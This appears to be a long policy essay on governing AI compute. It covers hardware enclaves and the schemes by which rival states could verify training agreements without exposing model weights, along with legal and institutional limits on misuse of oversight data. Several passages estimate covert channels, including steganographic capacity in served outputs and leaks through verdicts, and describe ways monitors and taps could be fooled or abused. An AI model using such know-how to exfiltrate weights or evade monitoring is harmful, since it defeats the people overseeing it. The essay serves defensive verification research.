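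Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle to using enclaves in AI governance. Customers can read open-source code and compile it themselves, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. A second signature from a chip maker in another country would help only if the developer's server refused to release the key without both signatures, and if both were tied to the same machine. TEE.fail shows that tying them to the same machine is easy to get wrong.

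### What stays visible

Even with a perfect enclave, the provider would still know the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours of use, which are enough to make the simple estimate of training compute in the first section. Cohere warns that the timing and size of requests, and the name of the model a customer calls, also remain visible. A competitor that owned the data centre could still watch a rival's service grow.

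Enclaves remove some of the provider's more precise readings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say enclaves disable debugging tools and the counters inside each chip, and Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling software switched off its own tracing. The provider can still measure power consumption and traffic between servers.

However, power readings can overstate how much work a GPU is doing. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests with standard software, protection reduced a GPU's output by 39% but its power draw by only 21%, from 687 to 543 watts. An observer who estimated the work from power alone would have overestimated it by about 30%. Well-tuned software would reduce the error, but the observer may not know which software a customer runs.

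### What oversight loses

If most large customers used enclaves, the effect on the four roles that Heim and colleagues gave providers would vary widely. A provider couldn't report on what customers did inside the enclaves. It would protect weights better than before, and it could still record who rents the chips and cut customers off. NVIDIA says the operator can power off the machine, block the network or refuse to start the job, so confidential computing offers no defence against the coercive threats described earlier.

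Encryption would hinder verification most. The provider would have to classify workloads from power use and network traffic, which a customer could disguise more easily when the provider can't compare them with readings from inside the chip. Cloud companies would also find it harder to report questionable behaviour, as Microsoft has proposed, because they would not see the prompts of someone who used a model to prepare a cyberattack. The developer might see them if its program inside the enclave kept a log.

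This gives governments a reason to resist enclaves. They could forbid them for large training runs or demand an exception for inspectors, but an exception would bring back the access that enclaves are meant to remove. If regulators only need to know how many chips a customer used, they can allow full protection with little loss of oversight. If they also need to know what the customer did with the chips, the customer will have to prove it, perhaps using the same hardware.

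## Checking compliance without seeing the model

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model unless the model passes certain safety tests during training. Each wants proof that the other complies, but neither will hand over its model. Several research groups have designed ways for one side to check whether the other followed such a rule while learning very little else.

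*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, gives a detailed overview of verification. It calls the party that must show compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover could be a company, or a state that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier could be a rival state or an international body. The paper considers only the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Checks limited to that scale would leave ordinary users alone but would also miss most small-scale uses of a dangerous model.

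### What the verifier has to establish

Organisations would first declare which large clusters they own and what they did with them. A declaration of use would contain the model weights, the training data, the code, and records of what users asked and what the model answered. Because this is nearly everything a thief would want, Baker and colleagues propose technology that lets the verifier run tests on the material without reading it. They consider declarations of ownership less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

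The verifier then has to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- The known clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large hidden clusters.

A cheating prover would pick the check it was most likely to pass, so the regime is only as good as the weakest of the four. Model secrets are at stake mainly in the first two. The other two are more about how many chips exist and how their time was used.

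Compliance with some narrow rules can be checked without access to models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check that a cluster serving users isn't also training a large model. The owner wires the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow line out. The slow line can carry text to users but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would have to enter the building and keep monitoring the wiring, but they would not need to see code. The main weakness is that developers keep getting better at training over slow connections, so the permitted speed might have to fall over time.

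### Six layers of verification and what each exposes

Baker and colleagues group more than twenty methods into six layers, each of which could in principle establish all four points by itself. They discuss abuse for only some of the layers, so parts of the last column below are inferred from what each layer has access to.

| Layer | How it works | Sensitive material within reach | Who could abuse it |
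|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of what it ran | Code, data and weights on the chip | The chip maker, or whoever approves the chip's system software |
| Network taps | Added devices sample the traffic between chips or servers | Pieces of weights, data and code in transit | Whoever builds the taps or analyses the recordings |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power draw and similar signals, and separate machines re-run some of the work | The timing and scale of all work, and the declared models and data during a re-run | The makers of the sensors, or the staff who run the separate machines |
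| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Whatever employees know | A verifier that uses the contact to recruit spies |
| Interviews | The verifier questions employees | Methods and plans that people carry in their heads | Interviewers who ask about more than the rule |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other, as they already do | Anything the service can reach | The intelligence service |

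The layer built into the chips gives the clearest view of what the chips do, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Replacing four million flawed H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to secure because their designers don't have to compete on speed. Interviews need little new technology. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

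Using several layers at once makes violations much harder to hide. If each of six layers independently missed a given violation 30% of the time, all six would miss it with a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. But each layer also adds a way for secrets to leak, and a spy needs only one. If each layer had a 3% chance per year of leaking something important, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. These numbers are invented, and intelligence services will spy with or without an agreement. Still, the added risk of leaks is a reason to stop adding layers once the existing ones detect violations reliably.

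### Re-running samples in a jointly guarded cluster

Baker and colleagues describe components that combine into a system that releases little more than a verdict on compliance. Such a system could check the training run from the earlier example, which used 100,000 chips for 90 days.

Before the training run, the prover (the party being checked) and the verifier install network taps that both have examined. The taps have no internet connection. They keep only random samples, because a connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. During the run, the prover saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Afterwards, it declares the code, the data and the checkpoints.

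The checking happens in a much smaller cluster, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust their results. The prover controls the space around the machines, monitoring every outgoing line, shielding the room against radio signals, and checking that nobody leaves with a storage device. A lot of information can enter the cluster, including the weights, but almost none can leave.

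The verifier now picks pieces of the run at random. For each piece, the trusted cluster loads a checkpoint, repeats the declared training on the declared data, and checks that the result approximately matches the next checkpoint. The trusted cluster also compares the recorded traffic with what the declared work should have produced, and it can run any required safety tests on the finished model. Before releasing the outgoing message, the prover reads it to confirm that it contains only the expected verdict.

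Sampling keeps the amount of recomputation low. If the verifier divides the run into 100,000 equal pieces and repeats 100 of them, the check takes 9,000 chip-days, or nine days on 1,000 chips. If the prover misreported 3% of the pieces, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it misreported only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. The method therefore suits rules where small violations matter little.

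A test can also fail for innocent reasons, and then somebody has to investigate. Pre-written software leaks the least but can't investigate beyond the checks it was written to run. Human auditors can, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues mention that volunteer auditors could be physically isolated. An AI auditor's memory could be wiped, though each side would have to trust the auditor's model and the machines it ran on.

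Other parts of the system don't work yet. When Baker and colleagues wrote, nobody had a complete method for matching recorded traffic to the high-level code in a declaration. Tapping the connections between individual chips would also require changes to some of the most advanced and proprietary hardware in the data centre. The taps can read only unencrypted traffic, so a developer that protects its chips with confidential computing would have to turn off encryption between them or release the keys to machines the developer can watch. This could weaken that protection, even though the check is intended to protect secrets.

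### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording traffic only where it enters and leaves the data centre. Their gateway would sit on every line between the cluster and the outside world and hash the traffic. The verifier would receive the hashes, and the prover would keep the original data.

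Later, the verifier can choose a hash and demand the data used to produce it. The prover sends the data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks whether the result produces the same hash. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the prover a copy of everything on the line to the verifier. The prover can recompute the hashes and check that nothing else is being sent. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the prover's equipment hasn't altered the hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the outcome. Another component rewrites the parts of each message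 that could carry hidden information and sends messages on a fixed schedule.

A hash can still reveal the text behind it, because anyone who guesses that text can confirm the guess. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens or a larger block of traffic.

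The design is conceptual, and when the paper appeared nobody had tested the whole arrangement or had outside specialists try to defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues mention a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times as much. The gap isn't very worrying, since the simulation was written in Python and others have built hardware that does similar rewriting at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

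The paper also leaves out much of what a regime would need, including physical surveillance of the building, hidden clusters, and whether the declared work is allowed. The gateway wouldn't stop secret work inside the cluster, but it would make the results hard to get out. For misuse, the biggest omission is the facility that repeats the computations, because it would hold the prover's data in readable form.

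The gateway would also create an archive that could become a target for hackers or a state with a legal order. The prover has to keep everything it might need to reproduce, including the model's answers to users, for as long as the agreement requires, so the archive would contain conversations that a developer might otherwise delete. Cankaya and colleagues treat this storage mainly as a question of cost. They put the upper limit at about 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips, and the disks at about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

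### FlexHEG and its authors on abuse

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the check next to the chip. The design, called FlexHEG, seals each AI chip or group of chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a security processor of the kind described earlier. All data going in or out passes through this processor, which can encrypt it and sign statements about it. The guarantee processors in a cluster can combine their statements to show, for example, that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and its makers could also design it to destroy the AI chip.

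*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly because different parties may need to make them, which would prevent one supplier from controlling both.

FlexHEG could verify much more than a gateway at the edge of the building, but misusing it would also do more damage. The guarantee processor has access to nearly everything the AI chip handles, and it can be programmed to block work as well as report it. Aarne and Petrie point out that large-scale violations of training rules would require many compromised devices, while extracting a powerful model might require only one.

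Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide regime to control compute would have "significant potential for abuse". On surveillance, Aarne and Petrie reply that the devices allow only deliberate verification, so users always know what they are verifying and can refuse an illegal demand. They add that a determined state can easily watch people with existing technology. They would put enforcement functions only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices, and suggest that the chips could always permit some basic level of computing, whatever rules states later adopted.

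The right to refuse a check offers a prover limited protection. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that a prover who refuses is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A government could also sell chips only to customers who agree to its checks. The point about existing surveillance applies mainly to a state watching people on its own territory. A foreign government usually can't see what a developer's chips are doing, and FlexHEG would give it a standard way to request that information.

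Petrie and colleagues argue more convincingly that devices without enforcement functions give states no new power to coerce, but whether this holds depends on a detail of their own design. They suggest that guarantee processors might block a chip unless it installs an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by withholding one, even if the agreement provides only for verification, just as an issuer could by refusing to renew an operating licence.

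### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace some of this hardware. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that it had followed a rule while keeping its model private. Proving every step of a large computation takes a lot of extra work, which two recent designs reduce by checking samples.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method for catching a server that secretly uses another model. The server commits to all the intermediate values that the model supposedly produced while answering a question. The client then follows randomly chosen paths through the network and checks whether the values fit the correct weights. The attacks that the method's designers tried failed. But in the idealised version, the client looks up the true weights along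 each path, so the method doesn't by itself keep the model secret from the client.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to train or run a model. During the job, the company records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of the network. If the customer asks for a check, an enclave (protected hardware) repeats a few small parts of the job and compares the results. This keeps a proprietary model hidden from the customer and avoids running the whole job inside an enclave. Between rival states, this design would still need a guarded room much like the trusted cluster to prevent physical attacks on the enclave.

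### How much could leak through a verdict

These designs can protect weights partly because the files are so large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made this argument early on, proposing that developers limit how much data can leave a data centre. A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up

10¹² × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits.

A line that carries 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in

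8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If only 1,000 bits could leave per day, the transfer would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ days, or about 22 million years.

A limit of 1,000 bits a day allows 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, too few for the verifier to steal the model even if every verdict secretly encoded part of its weights. If the true leak were a million times larger, copying the weights would still take 22 years.

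The calculation applies to a room that sends out only verdicts. A data centre that serves users has to send out text all day. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a thief who controlled all the outputs of a 200,000-chip cluster at full load could hide about 40 megabits of data per second in those outputs, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. By comparison, they estimate that faked hardware failures could leak about 1,000 bits a day.

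The estimate of 40 megabits already assumes a strong defence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this defence, which checks whether the claimed model is likely to have produced each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the check cuts the hidden capacity from about 17 bits per token to 0.1. Without it, the same cluster could leak the model in about 20 minutes. Making a model's answers exactly reproducible would remove most of the remaining capacity, and they cite DeepSeek's V4 model as evidence that a developer can do this at scale with little loss of speed.

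A simple cap on outgoing data is less promising for busy services. In a discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong, defenders of the method said it assumes that normal traffic and the weights are similar in size. At full load, the cluster of 200,000 chips would produce about 35 trillion tokens a day. At 17 bits each, that is about 73 terabytes, which would still be seven times the size of the model after tenfold compression. A cap would work better for a training cluster, or for a model the developer uses only internally.

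### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A valuable training idea may be only a few thousand bits long. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at 8 bits each. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression with language models can shrink ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of its size. The page would then take 2,400 bits, which could leave through a channel limited to 1,000 bits a day in less than three days. There is no established measure of how much text a good idea needs, but many would surely fit on a page. The training method might therefore leak within a week, even under a limit that protects the weights for 22 million years.

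Rinberg and colleagues' main experiment seems to support this, but only weakly. A small model generated ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, and a stronger model answered them. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model then corrected its answers to 23% of the problems that it had got wrong and the stronger model had got right. But it still corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from reworking the problems rather than from the stronger model's ten bits of information.

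The choice of questions matters as much as the number of bits the verifier receives. Suppose the verifier can repeatedly ask whether a run used more than some number of operations, choosing a new number each time. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten questions could narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range. The verifier would then have learned a commercial secret from a test meant to reveal only compliance. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this.

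Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover check the content of outgoing messages as well as their length. This is easiest if the prover knows which tests the verifier will run, but then it can also prepare for them. As a compromise, the two sides could agree on the form of the answers and the number of questions while the verifier keeps some test cases secret. These rules would protect the prover's methods better than only limiting the number of bits sent.

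### Vetting the verifier's own devices

The verifier's equipment could itself be used for spying, as the hidden antennas reported in Iraq suggest. A tap might contain a transmitter or a way to shut down the cluster. The verifier, in turn, worries that the prover has altered the tap to give false readings, so both sides need to know what is inside it.

Baker and colleagues want these devices to be as simple as possible, with open designs that all parties share and perhaps develop together. The prover could watch the manufacturing and scan each finished device. It could also take a random sample of devices, strip their chips layer by layer, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details measured in nanometres. The inspection destroys the chip, so the prover must infer from the sample that the devices in its data centre are clean.

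Even if a chip matches its published design, the design could contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard for generating random numbers. They recommend that rivals design sensitive parts together and justify each choice, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single method is enough to verify a chip against a highly capable adversary.

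The trusted cluster and the gateway avoid part of this problem. In the trusted cluster, a hidden function in the verifier's machines does little harm as long as the prover controls everything that leaves the room. The verifier could then never take the machines back, because they might have stored what they processed. In the gateway, each side relies on its own processors and observes the signals from the other's, so the prover can guard against spying without knowing everything about the verifier's chips. Sabotage remains a risk, because a device connected to a working data centre could disrupt it without sending anything out.

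### What happens if the technology isn't ready

Baker and colleagues say little or no work was being done in early 2025 on the technical problems they list. They mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, about 1% of the compute cost of the training run in the example. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect most of the methods they review to need years of research. Petrie and colleagues think strong physical security and sophisticated verification protocols could take several years.

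Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful that states could verify an agreement soon, because giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. That may be true, but if states signed an agreement before anyone had built and tested these devices, verification would depend on visits, interviews and temporary access to code. Those methods are the most practical at short notice, but they give a dishonest verifier more opportunities to learn confidential information.

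## Rules and institutions that limit misuse

Even with encryption, oversight would leave regulators with customer files, usage totals and inspection reports, and only rules can limit what people do with them. The most reliable rule is to collect less, since neither a state nor a hacker can obtain a record that nobody made.

### Collecting less

Lu recommends limiting reports to usage figures and transaction data, and limiting which companies the rules cover. A law could make such a report a form with fixed fields, such as the customer's verified identity, the dates of a run and whether it passed the threshold. A yes-or-no answer on the threshold would keep the developer's exact budget out of the file. The form would mainly restrain the regulator, because a provider could go to court if officials demanded more.

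Regulators learn less from a short form, as Lu accepts, so they will keep asking for more fields. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record only essential data, yet they suggest that future thresholds could consider a model's training data, its architecture and how far it acts without supervision. Such thresholds would probably identify dangerous models better than compute alone, but the records needed to apply them would be far more useful to a competitor. Requiring a legislative vote on each new field would at least make the additions public.

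Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so that the government holds files on a few customers instead of all of them. How well this protects customers depends largely on how providers form their suspicions. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large workloads, ten of which break the rules, and uses a classifier that correctly identifies 95% of both violating and compliant workloads. It would flag nine or ten violating workloads and about 50 compliant ones, so roughly five reports in six would be false alarms.

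Human review would remove many false reports. But a provider that can be fined for missing a violation, and never for a false report, has little reason to screen reports strictly. American banks are in much the same position, and they filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A provider that owns part of a customer, however, has an incentive not to report that customer.

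Deleting records early limits what a thief can get from one break-in. The international standard for banks is to keep records for at least five years. If a compute regulator kept monthly usage figures that long, a thief could take 60 months of every large developer's history at once, compared with 12 if the regulator deleted the figures after a year. It couldn't delete them much sooner, because officials need several months of data to notice that a developer has split a run among providers. The regulator should keep the logs of who looked at the files for much longer. In Athens, Vodafone's command log went back only five days, which hampered investigators.

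For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the customer's own government. An American provider would report a German customer's training run to the German government, on condition that Germany and the United States exchange some information. This should make oversight more acceptable in Germany, but it restrains the United States only weakly. The American government could still order the provider to hand over its records, and an agreement to share information broadly would give it the same data. The proposal doesn't protect customers in countries that aren't allies.

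### Limiting what officials may do with data

A purpose limit forbids officials to use data for anything except the task they collected it for. Existing penalties are poorly suited to enforcing such limits. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, for example, federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority face up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. An official who sold a developer's training schedule would break this law, but one who used the schedule to prepare for a trade negotiation, or passed it to another agency under another statute, probably wouldn't.

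A government's existing legal powers can also override its promise to limit how it uses data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's government promised users of TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, that it would use their data only to trace contacts. In January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the criminal procedure code, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

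German law forbade the police to use data from the contact-tracing app Luca. Police in Mainz obtained some anyway in late 2021, with the local health office's help, while investigating a death. Prosecutors later apologised. A compute law would therefore need a clause that overrides general powers to demand data, and someone outside the oversight agency to check that officials obey it.

### Separating cloud businesses from AI businesses

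Heim and colleagues want rules that make providers sufficiently independent of the developers they serve. The mildest option is an information barrier, which forbids cloud staff from sharing customers' records with colleagues who build or sell AI models. The strictest would put the cloud and AI businesses under different owners, perhaps through antitrust law. A provider that broke the rules might lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips.

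Amazon's online marketplace is a useful precedent because Amazon both runs it and sells on it. In 2020, the European Commission preliminarily found that Amazon used non-public data about independent sellers to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in December 2022 it made a binding commitment, monitored by an independent trustee, to stop using such data to compete with those sellers. The EU's Digital Markets Act now imposes a similar ban on large platforms, though it covers a company's cloud business only if the Commission designates that business.

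It is much harder for a trustee to check whether a cloud executive mentioned a rival's chip order in conversation than to check which data goes into a pricing algorithm. Full separation would remove the motive for such conversations, but it would be very costly for a company like Google, which designs its chips, data centres and models together. Governments are unlikely to break up their leading AI companies over a kind of misuse that nobody has yet documented. Monitored barriers are more realistic, and would make it risky for a product team to request a competitor's usage data in writing.

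Regulators have conflicts of interest too. The US Commerce Department, for example, both licenses chips and promotes American AI. Heim and colleagues propose a central AI authority within that department, and they see an advantage in having one department handle both industrial opportunity and risk. For preventing misuse, this is a bad arrangement. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body, largely because of this conflict.

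### Nationality rules and Microsoft's "digital escorts"

Vetting and nationality rules are meant to keep out employees whom a foreign state might recruit or threaten. Employers apply the rules, usually under a security agency's supervision. At the Pentagon, such a rule failed for about a decade even though the arrangement in place there was designed to comply with it.

The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft had engineers in many countries, including China, so it paired them with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who carried out the engineers' remote instructions. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) revealed this arrangement and reported that some escorts were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned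 barely more than the minimum wage. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica, the nonprofit newsroom that ran the investigation, that an escort would have no idea if a script labelled as a server repair did something harmful.

Several layers of supervision missed that engineers in China were helping maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the Pentagon. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had left key details out of the security plans it gave the Pentagon. According to a policy brief by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, Microsoft may also not have fully informed Kratos, the outside firm it paid to assess its compliance. Engineers in China had also helped maintain cloud systems for other departments, including Commerce, which licenses chip exports. There is no report that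 licensing files were on those systems.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025. In August, the Pentagon sent the company a letter of concern and demanded an outside audit. It also ordered a separate investigation into whether the programme's staff had harmed its code, according to the Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. New rules in September barred personnel from adversarial countries and required escorts to understand the technology they supervised. In December, President Trump signed a ban into law in the annual defence bill.

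Accounts differ on whom the ban covers. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, describe it as a ban on anyone based in China or another adversarial country. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a trade summary written before the bill was signed, says it applies to citizens of those countries, even if Americans supervise them. A rule based on location would admit a Chinese citizen in Singapore whose parents in Shanghai could be threatened. A rule based on citizenship would exclude that person, but also a Chinese engineer who has lived in Seattle for twenty years.

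No public evidence shows that any of these engineers misused their access, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the results of its audit or investigation. The exposure was still serious, because Chinese law could have required the engineers to help with intelligence work.

Europeans have the same worry about American staff. In January 2026, Amazon opened a "sovereign" cloud in Germany and said that only employees living in the EU would operate it. This excludes engineers in the US, much as the US ban excludes those in China. But Amazon is still an American company, so the cloud can still be subject to American orders.

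### Managed access for chemical and nuclear inspectors

Rival countries will insist on having their own citizens in an international inspectorate, so it can't exclude them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead limits what inspectors may see, record and repeat. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, so trade secrets were a concern from the beginning.

The strictest procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention is the challenge inspection, in which one member state has inspectors sent to a suspect site in another at short notice. Under the convention's managed access rules, the host may protect secrets by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It may also restrict chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present, or let inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds full access,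 it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

Managed access would work rather well for counting chips. The operator of a data centre could switch off its screens, cover its customers' labels and let inspectors choose which racks to open. If 5% of the racks contained undeclared chips, inspectors who opened 60 at random would find at least one of those racks about 95% of the time. Managed access works less well for checking what the chips computed, because the evidence inspectors need is then the sensitive material itself.

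The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors, sets out its detailed secrecy rules in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires and may not record unrelated things they see. They may not pass information to any government, including their own. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its sites, and sensitive plans may be kept locked up at the site.

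The organisation's head can discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so a court can try them. However, the annex exempts the organisation from liability for its employees' breaches, so a company whose secrets leaked could not claim compensation from it. A compute regime would probably need a compensation fund to earn developers' trust, although no fund could cover the full value of a frontier model.

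The best-documented breach involved a dispute about findings, not industrial espionage. Inspectors investigated an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), a staff member who had played a minor part in the inquiry later wrote his own assessment. He gave outside professors a USB drive with material from the organisation's most secret category. His assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. A former colleague also kept discussing confidential material with staff after leaving. The breach investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had passed the assessment to the website.

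Both men refused to cooperate, and their supporters regard them as whistleblowers. The investigators came from outside, but the OPCW was still reporting on two critics of its own work. Its main remedies were more training, annual pledges by staff and a review of its rules. More training seems a weak remedy, since both men had signed secrecy agreements and one had acted against explicit instructions.

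Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention is less tested than its reputation suggests, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. States have also reserved the right to resist. A 1998 US law, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and states can reject individual inspectors. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that most states have accepted, a state may limit inspectors' access to protect commercially sensitive information, an arrangement called managed access. The agency may still do whatever it needs to give credible assurance that the state is complying.

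Information has still leaked from the IAEA. Roger Richter, an American inspector, resigned in 1981 and told a US Senate committee about the agency's work in Iraq, days after Israel bombed a reactor there. In 2012, hackers published experts' contact details they had taken from an old IAEA server. The agency's restricted reports on Iran routinely reach the press within hours.

In May 2025, the IAEA said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran rejected the report and accuses the agency of passing information to Israel, which the agency denies. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claim. An inspected state has a reason to spy on its inspectors, because it can hide evidence if it knows what they suspect. A compute regime would have to protect its inspection plans from developers and their governments as carefully as it protected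 developers' secrets.

### A Financial Action Task Force for compute

Heim and colleagues suggest that an international body for compute could resemble the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF writes standards, sends experts from member states to review other members' laws, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Being listed harms a country because foreign banks become wary of it.

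Under Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards, banks report suspicious transactions to a national agency. The agencies exchange information case by case, many of them through a separate network called the Egmont Group, and FATF itself holds no files on bank customers. A compute regime with a similar design would not need a central store of usage data, which would be the most attractive target for spies. But if a developer split a training run among several countries, no agency would see the whole run.

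The Egmont Group also set a rare precedent by punishing a member for protecting shared information poorly. In 2017, it suspended Nigeria's financial intelligence agency over concerns about confidentiality and the agency's lack of independence from the anti-corruption police. Nigeria passed a law to make the agency independent, and the group lifted the suspension in 2018. The penalty worked because Nigeria had more to lose from the suspension than the other members did. Powerful states are harder to discipline. FATF's reviewers found in 2016 that the United States did not meet the standard on identifying companies' real owners, yet FATF never put it on its public list of countries with deficient controls.

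Heim and colleagues point out that most states want to stop terrorist financing, but some may doubt the risks of AI and use lax rules to attract business, as Ireland did with low taxes. They suggest a club whose members get advanced chips only if they follow the standards. This would encourage states to join, but it depends on the United States and its partners keeping their lead in making the chips. The leading members could also threaten to expel a country during an unrelated dispute. To prevent this, expulsion would need to require a published finding and a vote that no single supplier controlled.

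### The "Digital Switzerland" idea

In 2017, Microsoft proposed that technology companies become a trusted and neutral "Digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere and refuses to help any government attack them. A neutral provider could in theory hold compute records that rival states would not trust each other to keep.

Heim and colleagues cite the war in Ukraine as a sign that such voluntary norms are limited. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Microsoft helped defend the Ukrainian government's networks, and SpaceX provided free Starlink access. Defending a customer under attack arguably fits the 2017 promise, but Microsoft also suspended new sales in Russia. Later that year, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Even someone who agrees with each of these choices could conclude that they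 were political.

A company also can't be neutral towards a state that can prosecute its managers. Even Swiss neutrality has served as cover for espionage. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and read many of the messages. The ownership became public in 2020, half a century after the purchase.

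### Catching misuse

Access logs record who opened a file or changed a machine. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon's September 2025 rules require logs to identify the escort, the foreign engineer, the engineer's country of origin and the commands executed. These logs help only if the person reading them understands the commands and doesn't work for the person who issued them.

An outside auditor could check a random 2% of lookups in a compute regulator's database and ask for the reason behind each. An official who made ten improper lookups would then have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of being caught, assuming the auditor recognised them as improper. The chance would exceed half only after about 35 improper lookups. A single look at a rival's training schedule would go undetected 98% of the time. Because there are few frontier developers, the auditor should check every lookup of their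 files and sample the rest.

The US National Security Agency's experience with audits is mildly encouraging. Its inspector general told Congress in 2013 that the agency had confirmed twelve cases since 2003 in which staff deliberately misused surveillance systems. In one case, a man searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit found this within four days. But several cases were discovered only because the employee confessed, so nobody knows how many the audits missed.

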